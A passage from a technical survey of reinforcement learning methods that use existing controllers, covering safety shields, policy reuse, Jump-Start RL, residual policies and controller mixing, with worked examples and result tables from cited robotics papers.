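|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, risk limit 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one clearly performed best. An agent trained with a shield never tries the blocked actions, so it never learns that they lead to collisions. Its network still assigns those actions a value, based on similar actions that were safe, so the agent may choose them once the shield is removed.

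The penalties for blocked actions only partly solved this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that they may be harder to learn from than collisions because they come too early, when an action might lead to a collision several steps later.

With a shield, all four agents won about equally often, including the one that had trained without it. In this test, then, using a shield during training prevented collisions but hardly improved the final result. If accidents in training are harmless, as in a simulator, the designer could train without the shield and add it afterwards.

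Strict shields can also reduce performance while they are on. In an experiment with a more cautious Snake agent, a limit of 0.01 gave slightly lower training rewards than a limit of 0.5. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk of collision, so the opponent sometimes finished its own apples first.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results after the shield is removed. The six tasks are set on small grids, and the agent can't observe the whole state. In one, for example, it must reach a goal without meeting a patrolling robot. The shield blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely, so it needs to know which state changes are possible but not how probable they are.

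Rewards in these tasks are rare, and the shield helped the agent survive long enough to find them. In a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps.

In some runs, the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability that the shield applied. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks:

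| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The main difference from Snake is probably that these agents trained for another 4,000 episodes after the shield was gone and could learn which actions to avoid, whereas the Snake agents went straight from shielded training to a test. Even so, removing the shield suddenly caused violations in nearly half of the remaining episodes. With gradual removal, the shield still blocked most dangerous actions but occasionally let one through, so the agent could learn from a few mistakes at a time.

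The tasks also differed in how much the learner needed help. In Snake, apples provide frequent rewards, and an agent can learn to play well without a shield. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, many unshielded agents hardly ever reached the goal. In one task, unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner that the robots couldn't reach. Their average reward was −100, while the best possible was 991.

However, a shield doesn't lead the agent towards the goal. In a task where the agent has to escape from a faster robot, an agent taking random actions reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield rarely had any actions to block in this task, and it improved the trained agent only marginally.

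### Shields with a budget of risk

A fixed limit on the risk of each action doesn't control the total risk. If each of 100 decisions independently carries a 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. A 1% limit would also block an action with a 2% risk, even if the agent took no other risks and the designer would accept a 5% risk overall.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding the remaining risk budget to the state. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget for each state that might follow. These budgets must meet two conditions:

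- Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, can't exceed the current budget.
- No state can get a budget below the lowest risk that is achievable from there.

Suppose the budget is 5% and an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. From A, the agent can avoid all danger, but from B the lowest achievable risk is 4%. The agent could assign 2% to A and 8% to B, which averages 5%. It could not assign 7% to A and 3% to B, although the average is the same, because no policy can reduce the risk from B below 4%.

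Any policy that follows these rules keeps the total risk within the original budget, during training and afterwards. The rules still allow the best safe policy, or one arbitrarily close to it if the program can only approximate the lowest achievable risks. An ordinary shield with a limit for each action offers neither guarantee. But the method requires knowing the exact probabilities of all changes of state that affect safety.

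Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, remove this requirement by training a critic to estimate future safety costs. They give an example with a cost budget of 0.5, in which the best permitted policy takes a costly action half the time and a safe one otherwise. An ordinary shield would block the costly action completely. PROSH instead mixes the learner's action probabilities with a backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost. Leaving out discounting, the backup action's share is

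(expected cost of the learner's choice − budget) / (expected cost of the learner's choice − cost of the backup action)

whenever the learner's choice would exceed the budget. If the learner's choice has an expected cost of 0.8 and the backup action a cost of 0.2, the share is 0.3/0.6, or one half.

The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If its estimates are off by at most Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With Δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the excess can reach 10, which is as much as the entire budget in some of the experiments. The proof that the method preserves the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

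PROSH mostly kept costs below the limit on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. On two tasks where the robot had to reach a goal past hazards, it earned less reward than two competing methods, but both repeatedly exceeded the limit.

### Shields that learn during training

Brorholt and colleagues' shield is given the possible changes of state and estimates a range for the probability of each by counting how often it occurs while the agent trains. Every 1,000 episodes, the shield uses these ranges to recompute the risk of each action. The ranges are wide when there is little data, so an action's risk may be known only to lie between 10% and 30%. If the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks that action and an optimistic one allows it.

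The cautious version can keep repeating its mistakes. If it blocks an action because there is little data on it, the agent collects no more, and the range stays wide. In a task where one aircraft had to avoid another, the agents first found an imperfect route. The shield then kept them on it because it had less data on the alternatives and rated them as riskier. As a result, cautious shields did not always produce safer policies than optimistic ones.

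To remedy this, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. In two of the five tasks, agents that could not ignore the shield missed better routes. However, with this change the shield no longer prevents every dangerous action during training, which may be unacceptable on a real machine.

In the gravity task, agents earned less when their shield had to learn the danger model. Averaged over 100 training runs, agents with the cautious adaptive shield earned 8.27, with 4.0% of episodes unsafe. Agents whose shield had the true probabilities from the start earned 19.86 at a similar risk of 4.5%. Agents without a shield earned 30.35, but 99.2% of their episodes ended in the well.

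## Letting the controller take some of the actions during training

A shield overrides the learner only when an action looks dangerous. Designers can also let an existing controller make ordinary decisions during training, so that the data include successful episodes from the start. The learner keeps its full set of actions and can usually act alone after training. Most of these methods need an off-policy learner. They differ mainly in whether chance, time or estimated values determine if the controller or the learner acts at each step.

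### By chance: policy reuse

*Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) deals with a robot that has learned to reach one place in a building and now has to reach another. The old policy serves as the controller. At step h of each episode, the robot follows it with probability ψₕ. Otherwise the learner takes either the action with the highest Q-value or a random one.

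In the experiments, ψₕ started at 1 and shrank by 5% per step, and the learner took its best action with probability 1 − ψₕ whenever it acted. The three probabilities are therefore ψₕ for the controller, (1 − ψₕ)² for the learner's best action and ψₕ(1 − ψₕ) for a random one:

| Step | Controller | Learner's best action | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 51% | 24% | 25% |
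| 31 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| 61 | 5% | 91% | 4% |

The random actions are necessary because the old policy alone would take the robot to the old goal, as *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. Rana and colleagues object that the method is unsuitable for real robots because it doesn't check that the random actions are safe.

Fernández and Veloso tested policy reuse on a simulated office floor of 24 by 21 squares. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.95. When the reused policy's goal was in the same room as the new one, the average return over all training episodes so far passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled near 0.2. A learner that started from scratch and always took the action it rated highest reached almost 0.1 after 2,000 episodes. When the reused policy came from a very different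 task, the average stayed below 0.05.

These averages include the steps that the old policy chose. An earlier report, *Exploration and Policy Reuse* (Fernández and Veloso, 2005), also tested the learner without the old policy after every 100 episodes. When the old task was similar, the learner's return exceeded 0.3 after 400 episodes, which corresponds to reaching the goal in about 23 steps. When the old task was very different, the old policy delayed learning, but the learner eventually did about as well as learners that had started from scratch.

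If the designer doesn't know which old policy is suitable, the program can find out during training. At the start of each episode, it picks one of the old policies or the learner's current policy, with probability proportional to exp(τW), where W is that option's average return so far. The factor τ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per episode. After 1,000 episodes it is 50, so an option whose average return is 0.1 higher than another's is about 150 times as likely to be chosen. When all the old policies were unsuitable, this method did about as well as greedy learning from scratch.

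### By time: Jump-Start RL

Suppose crossing a corridor takes 20 correct steps, and the only reward is at the end. At every step, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other drops it into a pit, which ends the episode. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If a controller takes the first 17 steps, the agent completes the last three at random with probability 1/2³, or one in eight.

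Once the learner has mastered the last three steps, the controller can stop after step 14, and the learner again has a one-in-eight chance of getting the three new steps right. Repeating this until the learner takes every step itself requires about 52 episodes on average, counting only those up to the first success at each stage. With two stages of ten steps each, it would take 2,048.

The earlier corridor of 99 squares was easier because the agent could walk back after a wrong step. Even there, the coin-flipping agent's chance of reaching the lower exit rises from 1% to 95% if a controller first takes it to within five moves of that exit.

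Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general procedure:

1. Measure how many steps the controller needs on average to finish the task, and divide this number into n equal stages.
2. In each episode, let the controller choose the first h actions and the learner choose the rest. At first, h leaves only the last stage to the learner.
3. Train the learner on the resulting data.
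4. Evaluate the combination regularly. When it passes a threshold, reduce h by one stage.
5. Continue until h is 0 and the learner makes every choice.

In the experiments, training moved to the next stage when the moving average of the last three or five evaluations was within a set tolerance of the best earlier average. In a small test on a maze task, with one run per setting, final scores averaged 70 with a tolerance of 0% or 5%, and 54 with 15%. A loose tolerance lets training move on before the learner has mastered the current stage. The rule also doesn't require good performance, so a learner stuck at zero could still advance. A designer can prevent this by requiring a minimum average, such as the controller's own success rate.

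A simpler variant draws h at random for every episode and needs no threshold. On simulated grasping tasks, it learned more slowly at first but reached about the same final performance. The main benefit on these tasks seems to come from starting the learner in useful states, regardless of their order.

Jump-starting also suits on-policy methods such as PPO better than policy reuse does. The learner chooses every action after step h, so the designer can train on those steps and discard the earlier ones.

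### Which states the controller has to visit

The controller doesn't need to choose good actions, but it does need to visit the states that a good policy visits. Let dₕ(s) be the controller's probability of being in state s at step h, and dₕ*(s) the same probability for the best policy. Uchendu and colleagues assume that there is a number C such that, for every state and step,

dₕ*(s) ≤ C × dₕ(s)

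If the best policy spends half its time in some state and the controller spends 5% of its time there, C must be at least 10. If the controller never visits a state that the best policy visits, no finite C is large enough.

The always-down controller in the three-square corridor can meet this condition even when the upper exit gives a reward of 2. The best policy then acts only in s₁, where every episode starts. Once h reaches 0, the learner can try moving up from s₁.

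Under this assumption, a version of the method with ε-greedy exploration has an expected loss, compared with the best policy, of at most the order of

C × (H⁷ × S × A / T)^(1/3)

after T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. To keep this bound the same when H doubles, the number of episodes has to grow by a factor of 2⁷ = 128. In the corridor with pits, going from 20 to 40 steps makes random search about a million times longer. If C doubles, the number of episodes has to grow eightfold.

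The proof works backwards from the last step. At each stage, the learner trains only one decision and keeps the later ones fixed, so it solves a series of one-step problems. Since the best policy visits each state at most C times as often as the controller does, the learner's average error over the states the best policy visits is at most C times its average error over the states the controller visits. Adding up these errors over all H steps gives the bound. In the experiments, the learner updated all its decisions at once with Q-learning methods, which the proof doesn't cover.

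### Results with jump-starting

Some of the experiments used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a simulated hand that opens a door. The controller was a policy trained on recorded data with a method called implicit Q-learning. The researchers compared jump-starting a new learner with simply continuing to train the old policy, in both cases for a million steps. These are average scores over 20 runs:

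| Task and number of recorded steps | Continued training | Jump-start in stages | Jump-start with random h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 5.1 |
| Medium maze, 100,000 | 15.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 |
| Medium maze, 1 million | 92.4 | 93.1 | 86.3 |
| Door, 100,000 | 50.2 | 28.5 | 24.3 |

Jump-starting helped most in the maze when recorded data were scarce, and made little difference when they were plentiful. On the door task it did worse than continued training. Copying the controller's networks into the learner at the start raised jump-starting's result on that task to 38.7, still below the 50.2 for continued training.

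In another experiment, a simulated arm had to lift any object from a bin. A controller trained to copy 20 demonstrations succeeded 19% of the time, and a learner jump-started with that controller reached 91%. Without the jump-start, the same learning method never succeeded, even with the 20 demonstrations in its replay buffer. With 200 demonstrations, it did as well as the jump-started learner, at 92%.

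A controller for a related task can also help. One experiment used a controller that was good at lifting objects to train a robot arm to lift a particular object. The controller picked the right object only 5% of the time, but the learner still did much better with it than without it, probably because the controller brought the gripper to the objects.

### By estimated value

A schedule can drop the controller before the learner is ready or keep it too long. In *Learning of Long-Horizon Sparse-Reward Robotic Manipulator Tasks with Base Controllers*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2020) instead use the critic to choose between the two. The controller and the learner each propose an action, and the robot carries out whichever action the critic gives the higher Q-value. The critic's estimates are useless at first, so the program forces the controller's action with a probability that falls from 1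 to 0 over 50,000 steps.

The same comparison enters the critic's training target:

r + γ × max[Q(s′, learner's action), Q(s′, controller's action)]

With continuous actions, it is hard to find the highest Q over all actions, so actor-critic methods normally use the learner's action in the target. Suppose the controller has shown that moving down from s₃ in the three-square corridor is worth 1, but the learner would still move up, which has an estimated value of 0. The usual target for moving down from s₂ is then 0.9 × 0 = 0, while the new target uses the controller's action and is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The reward can therefore raise the estimates for earlier states before the learner can reach it.

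Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only when it completed the task. They compared it with a residual policy, which adds a learned correction to the controller's output. These are the success rates after training, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Controller | Residual policy | Choice by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 89.0% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
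| Put a cube into a cup | 57.7% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| Put a cup into another cup | 28.1% | 40.9% | 65.4% |

The last column gives results from tests in which the learner acted alone. The method also avoided most early failures. Across all of training, the robot stacked the cubes 87% of the time, close to the controller's 89%.

The comparison can include several controllers. In one test, a fast controller succeeded 64% of the time and a slow, more precise one 83%. A learner trained with both reached 86.5%, while one trained with only the slow controller reached 82%, slightly below the slow controller's own rate.

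Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, use the same comparison without forcing the controller's action at the start. Their controller is a network trained to copy human demonstrations. A real robot using this network hung a cloth on a hook in 65% of 20 trials. After 30,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 85%, while two other methods that used the same demonstrations reached 15% and 35%. In simulation, removing the comparison from the choice of action hurt learning, and removing it from the training target hurt learning more.

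Always taking the action with the higher estimate can hide the best action. Suppose the controller's action has an estimate of 0.5, and the learner proposes one that is worth 0.8 but still has its initial estimate of 0. If the estimates are in a table, the robot never tries the learner's action, so that action's estimate never changes. If an action is overestimated instead, the robot tries it and corrects the estimate.

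The remedy is to choose between the two actions by Boltzmann exploration, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 10, the robot would try the underestimated action about once in 150 visits. Hu and colleagues found that this helped when the learner received exact positions but wasn't essential when it received camera images, possibly because each update to an image network also changes the estimates for many similar situations. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same variant.

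Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the choice to teams of simulated robots. Each robot has two proposed actions, one from its controller and one from its learner, so a team of three has eight combinations, and the critics score all of them. When three robots had to push a package together, this method's average return was 21.3. When the whole team had to follow either the controllers or the learners, the average was 15.3, about the same as the 15.7 from the controllers alone. In that task, the controllers were often right for some robots and wrong for others at the same moment.

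### Extrapolated values

The training return can be misleading because most of it may come from the controller's actions. It helps to also track the learner's return when it acts alone, and the critic's average estimate for the learner's actions.

If the controller takes nearly all the actions, the critic has almost no data on the alternatives. The critic's network still extrapolates values for them, as it does for actions a shield blocks, and these values enter the training targets of earlier states. Suppose the controller's commands in some state lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and their estimated values rise from 0.5 to 0.7. A straight line through these values gives 1.4 for a command of 1. If the only reward is a single 1 at the goal, no command can be worth more than 1, and a command of 1 might cause a crash.

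The learner then moves towards a command of 1, because the critic gives it a high value. With γ = 0.99, the target for the previous step becomes about 1.39, so the error spreads backwards. Trying the command would soon correct the error, but the learner can't try it while the controller keeps acting.

Rana and colleagues saw learning fail in this way with a method that blends the controller's and learner's outputs into one action. When they gave the controller too much weight, the learner never learned to navigate to a goal. It also failed when the controller had too little weight, because the learner was then exploring almost without guidance.

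The clearest sign of extrapolation error in training curves is critic estimates that rise well above the returns the learner gets, or even above the highest possible return. The training return may look fine while the learner's return when acting alone stays near zero. Letting the learner act more often usually supplies the missing data. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) limits the problem by comparing only the learner's action with a recorded one, because the highest Q over all possible actions may lie where the critic has no data.

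### Regions the controller never visits

Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the 99-square corridor, and the lower exit gives a reward of 1 and the upper exit a reward of 2. A controller that always moves down gives the learner no experience of the upper half and may even make the upper exit harder to find. An agent that chose its moves by coin flip would be equally likely to reach either exit first. But with the controller, all the early rewards come from the lower exit, so the learner soon prefers to move down and would need a long run of exploratory moves to reach the top.

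Even a poor controller can help if it visits the right region. In Rana and colleagues' navigation task, a simple controller that headed for the goal and ignored obstacles sped up learning, and the learner ended up much better than the controller. A random controller gave no benefit. Uchendu and colleagues note that a controller that stands still is worse, because it uses up the first h steps of every episode until the last stage of training.

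A missed region is hard to detect from training curves. The learner's return may level off smoothly near the controller's, as it also does when the controller is already close to optimal. If the learner eventually finds the missing region, its return jumps after a long flat stretch. In Fernández and Veloso's tests with very different old tasks, the timing of this jump varied widely between runs.

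### Drops at handover

A learner that has acted only in the second half of each episode may do badly when it first has to act earlier. In Jump-Start RL, this gives the success rate a sawtooth curve. In the corridor with pits, it falls from nearly 100% to about one in eight each time the learner is given three more steps to control, then recovers. Handing over fewer steps at a time makes the drops smaller. If the success rate doesn't recover, the learner is stuck, and h should go back up.

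Copying the controller into the learner and then immediately dropping the controller can also make performance collapse. Uchendu and colleagues gave a moderately good policy an untrained critic. The critic's early estimates were close to arbitrary, and following them soon destroyed the policy's good behaviour. It is better to first run the copied policy unchanged for a while and train only the critic on the results.

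When actions are chosen by estimated value, the drop in return from removing the controller can stay hidden until the end of training. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, two robots carry a ball through a narrow passage, and the return is roughly minus the number of steps they take to reach the goal. In a version of the method that did not push the learners towards the controllers' actions, the controllers and learners together scored −81.6, but the learners alone scored −111.6. In the passage, the critics kept assigning higher values to the controllers' actions, so the robots kept using them, and nothing trained the learners to produce similar actions.

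Plotting the combination and the learner alone as separate curves makes this gap easy to see. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the learners towards the controllers' actions wherever the critics assign those actions higher values. The gap then almost disappeared, with the combination scoring −68.8 and the learners alone −68.9.

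## Learning corrections to the controller's output

In the methods described so far, either the controller or the learner chooses each action. If actions are numbers, such as motor commands, a program can instead combine their outputs. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1, and in some state the controller outputs 0.2 while the best command is 1.0. The learner can add a correction to the 0.2. Alternatively, the program can average the two commands, using weights that are fixed or based on how uncertain each one is.

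### Residual learning

Residual learning adds the two outputs:

a = ψ(s) + f(s)

Here ψ(s) is the controller's output and f(s) is the correction. The learner that supplies the correction is called a residual policy. In the example, it has to learn a correction of 0.8.

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, 2018) and Silver, Allen and colleagues (*Residual Policy Learning*, 2018) developed this method independently. The learner can treat the controller as part of the environment. It chooses a correction, the program adds the controller's output, and the learner receives a new state and reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the learner. Even on-policy methods such as PPO work, because the learner chooses every correction itself. Training never needs the controller's gradient, so the controller can be any program.

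The procedure with an actor-critic method is:

1. Set the last layer of the learner's network to zero. Every correction is then 0, and the agent starts out behaving exactly like the controller.
2. Keep the learner fixed and train only the critic, until the critic's error falls below a threshold.
3. At each step, add exploration noise to the learner's correction, add the controller's output, and execute the sum.
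4. Store the state, the correction, the reward and the next state in the replay buffer.
5. Update the critic and the learner from the buffer.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Silver and colleagues. Zeroing the last layer doesn't prevent learning, because that layer still receives signals from the layers below and its weights can change at the first update. Step 2 protects the starting policy from an untrained critic, as in the handover from a copied controller. The agent should explore during this step too, because the critic can't learn the effect of other corrections if every correction is 0.

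Silver and colleagues used an error threshold of 1.0 in all their experiments. Other tasks may need a different value, because the critic's error is normally a squared difference, so multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the error by 100. Even with the threshold, performance dipped early in training before recovering. A lower threshold made the dip smaller but hardly changed the total training time.

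### Tests of residual learning

Johannink and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. Their hand-made controller moved the gripper to the gap but did not react to the standing blocks. When these stood straight, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both alone and with learned corrections. The researchers then randomly left each standing block straight or turned it by 20° in either direction. The controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and in 15 of 20 with learned corrections.

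The policy learned small movements that nudge the blocks into line without tipping them. This took about 8,000 steps, or three hours on the robot. Reinforcement learning without the controller was slower and produced a worse policy.

A correction can also cancel a constant error. In simulation, the researchers added a bias of up to 0.2 to every command. The controller's return got much worse as the bias grew, but the return with learned corrections stayed about the same.

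Silver and colleagues used six simulated tasks, most of them with a deliberately flawed controller. These are approximate success rates on five of them, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Problem with the controller | Controller alone | With corrections | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target | Plans with a coarse set of moves | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Expects over five times as much friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
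| Pick up a block and place it | Overreacts, so the arm oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Drag a block with a hook, with noisy sensors | Relies on exact positions | 15% | 80% | Almost never succeeds |
| Drag varied objects over hidden bumps | Built for a cube on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | Succeeds only by luck |

In the sixth task, which the researchers scored by reward, residual learning also improved on the controller and learned faster than training from scratch. In the pick-and-place task, it needed about a tenth as much experience as learning from scratch. In the two pushing tasks, both methods took about equally long to reach 100% success, but residual learning performed much better during training.

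Some of this benefit comes from seeing the controller succeed. To measure how much, Silver and colleagues trained an ordinary learner and let the controller take some of the actions, much as in policy reuse. On the first pushing task, this learner was almost as fast as residual learning. On the noisy hook task, it achieved almost nothing in the first 5 million steps, probably because the controller kept dropping the hook. Residual learning reached 80% with the same controller, so correcting the controller must have been easier than learning the whole task from its few successes.

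### Limiting the correction

Large random corrections can ruin what the controller does well, so designers often limit their size. In the example, a limit of 0.3 would keep the command at or below 0.5.

An implementation can also limit the correction unintentionally. Many networks squash their output to between −1 and 1. A correction in that range is enough if the controller outputs 0.2 and the best command is 1.0. But if the controller outputs −0.5, even the largest correction gives only 0.5. If commands also range from −1 to 1, the correction needs a range of −2 to 2 to reach every command from every controller output.

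The effect of limiting corrections over many steps depends on the controller. If each command moves an arm a little further, small corrections can add up to a large change of position. A feedback controller counteracts this. The joint controller from the first section sends a command equal to the desired angle minus the actual one. With a steady correction of 0.3, the total command reaches zero when the joint is 0.3 past the desired angle. If a command of zero means no movement, the joint stops there and the learner can't push it further.

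Robotics researchers have recently used limited corrections to improve imitation policies, which are networks trained to copy demonstrations. These policies often fail because small errors accumulate until the robot is in a situation that no demonstration covered. A small correction at the right time can prevent this. Researchers leave the original network unchanged because retraining a large network takes a lot of computation and some designs contain steps that have no gradient.

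Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, tested this with two types of imitation policy on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with only 3 mm of clearance. They usually set the limit on corrections close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations, then adjusted it slightly. Too small a limit could reduce final success, while too large a limit slowed learning because random corrections made the robot fail and it rarely received a reward.

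The range of limits that worked was fairly wide but differed between tasks. Final success was similar for limits from 0.1 to 0.5 in the chair-pushing task and from 0.03 to 0.1 in the cube-stacking task. A limit of 0.5 copied from the chair task would therefore be far outside the range shown to work for stacking cubes.

Yuan and colleagues also introduced the corrections gradually. At each step, the program applied the correction with a probability that rose from 0 to 1 over a set period, and otherwise used the imitation policy alone. Learning could fail completely if this period was too short, and a long period was safe but slowed learning. With both the limit and the gradual start, success was near-perfect on almost all tasks. Without these two measures, residual learning improved one type of imitation policy on three of six tasks and did poorly with the other type.

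Small corrections also preserved the smooth motion of the demonstrations. Jump-Start RL, in which the imitation policy took only the first steps of each episode, was the best alternative, but it beat the imitation policy in only about half the cases. It also lost the smooth motion because it trained an entirely new policy.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, used a limit of 0.3 on a real wheeled robot with two arms, whose commands ranged from −1 to 1. Training took 25 to 40 minutes per task, and a person stepped in when the robot was about to fail. These are success rates over 20 trials per task:

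| Task | Frozen policy | One network for all corrections | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place bread on a plate | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Sweep up litter | 45% | 40% | 90% |
| Fetch bread from another table and place it | 22.5% | 27.5% | 40% |
| Average | 39.2% | 42.5% | 75% |

On the fetching task, a successful grasp counted as half a success. The method in the middle column used the same limit, so a suitable limit alone was not enough. Most of the improvement on the first two tasks came from using separate networks for the wheels and the arms. The full method also trained the critic to assign higher values to the human operator's corrections than to the learner's.

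The limit did matter on the fetching task. After the drive between tables, small errors in the robot's position often left the bread where the arm couldn't reach it. The wheels also stuck after long use. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to these hardware problems, which corrections of up to 0.3 were too small to overcome. They chose not to allow larger corrections because these would make exploration less stable.

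### Mixing with fixed weights

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, average the two outputs instead of adding them. If the learner outputs u(s), the executed command is

a = u(s)/(1 + λ) + λψ(s)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0, the learner acts alone. With λ = 1, both have equal weight, and with λ = 4 the controller has 80% of the weight. This average is the command a that minimises

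(a − u)² + λ(a − ψ)²

so λ sets how much a departure from the controller counts compared with a departure from the learner.

If the learner outputs 1.0 in the example, the executed command is 0.6 with λ = 1 and 0.84 with λ = 0.25.

Mixing makes training less erratic. Since it multiplies the learner's output by 1/(1 + λ), it multiplies the variance that luck in each batch of experience causes in the executed command by

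1/(1 + λ)²

The factor is 1/4 for λ = 1 and 1/25 for λ = 4.

This comparison holds the learning rate and the gradient's variance fixed. Mixing then also divides the intended part of each update by 1 + λ, so the update is no more accurate relative to its size. Dividing the learning rate by 1 + λ would reduce the variance of a single update by the same factor. Unlike a lower learning rate, mixing also steadily pulls the executed command towards the controller's output, which limits how far a series of bad updates can move the command.

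The cost is a possible bias. According to the theorem, the distance between the mixed policy and the best policy is eventually at most

λ/(1 + λ) × D

where D is the distance between the controller and the best policy. If distance means the difference between commands, D is 0.8 in the example. The bound is then 0.4 for λ = 1 and 0.16 for λ = 0.25, which matches the executed commands of 0.6 and 0.84.

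### When the learner cancels the controller

The bound rests on a premise that may not hold. The proof takes a learner that converges to the best policy as if there were no controller, so it outputs 1.0 in the example. But if the learner receives rewards for the mixed command, it can earn more by overshooting. To produce a mixed command of 1.0, it has to output

(1 + λ) × 1.0 − λ × 0.2

To produce the best command, the learner must output 1.8 for λ = 1 and 1.2 for λ = 0.25. If its range includes these values, it can cancel the controller's influence completely, and no bias remains. If its output can't exceed 1.0, the executed command reaches at most 0.6 for λ = 1 and 0.84 for λ = 0.25. The same range may be sufficient in other states. With λ = 1 and a best command of 0.5, for example, the learner only has to output 0.8.

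Whether the learner tries to cancel the controller depends on which action the program stores. If it stores the learner's own output, the controller acts as part of the environment, as in residual learning, and the learner can discover that overshooting earns more reward. If it stores the mixed command, an off-policy critic learns the values of executed commands. The learner then aims for an output of 1.0, but the robot keeps executing 0.6. The critic also has to extrapolate to commands above 0.6, because with λ = 1 the robot never executes them in that state.

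The theorem's measure of distance is a further problem. Cheng and colleagues use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Their proof treats mixing as a random choice between the two commands. With λ = 1, an agent that chose this way would execute 1.0 half the time and 0.2 half the time, so its distance from the best policy would be 0.5, which equals the bound. But averaging the commands always produces 0.6, which the best policy never chooses, so the actual distance is 1. The bound therefore fails in this example unless distance means the difference between commands.

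Even with that correction, the bound doesn't show how much return the agent loses. A command of 0.6 instead of 1.0 might delay a robot slightly or make it miss its target.

### Choosing the weight

Cheng and colleagues tested mixing on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling one car in a line of traffic, and driving a simulated racing car. In the first two, the best fixed values of λ were about 4 and 5, which gave the learner about a fifth or a sixth of the weight. Results with a small λ were poor on average and varied widely between training runs. They varied little when λ was very large, but the learner could then hardly improve on the controller. The best weight presumably depends on the amount of training, since a learner with more experience needs less help from the controller.

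A large λ can also keep the system stable during training. If the controller is robust enough, the state eventually stays within a distance of its target that has the form

M + L/(1 + λ)

M depends on errors in the model used to design the controller, and L depends on how far the learner's output can differ from the controller's. For example, with M = 1 and L = 4, the distance is 3 for λ = 1 and 1.8 for λ = 4. The guarantee requires limits on both the model's errors and the learner's output. In the pole-balancing experiment, the region the system stayed in shrank as λ grew.

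Instead of fixing λ, the program can base it on the critic's latest error, δ. This is the difference between the critic's estimate for the previous step and the target from that step's reward and the next estimate:

λ = λ_max(1 − e^(−C|δ|))

With λ_max = 4 and C = 1, an error of 2 gives λ = 3.5, and an error of 0.1 gives λ = 0.4. If the learner outputs 1.0 in the example, the executed command rises from 0.38 to about 0.78 as the error falls from 2 to 0.1. This version had low variance and good results on all three tasks, and it produced the best racing policy.

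The critic's error is an imperfect measure of how much the learner has learned. If a reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, a perfect critic predicts 1 and is still wrong by 1 every time, so the controller keeps a large share. Before the agent has found any reward, a critic that predicts zero everywhere makes no errors, so the program relies on the learner before it has learned anything.

### Fusion by uncertainty

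Bayesian controller fusion, the method of Rana and colleagues, bases the weights on a different measure of uncertainty. It represents each output as a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Multiplying the two distributions and rescaling the result gives another normal distribution, from which the agent draws its command. If the subscript L stands for the learner and C for the controller, its mean and variance are

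μ = (μ_L σ_C² + μ_C σ_L²)/(σ_C² + σ_L²)

σ² = σ_L² σ_C²/(σ_C² + σ_L²)

Each mean is multiplied by the other side's variance, so the more certain side has more influence. The formula for the mean is the same as in fixed-weight mixing, with λ = σ_L²/σ_C². In the example, if the controller's deviation is 0.2 and the learner's mean is 1.0, the results are:

| Learner's deviation | Equivalent λ | Fused mean | Fused deviation |
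|---|---|---|---|
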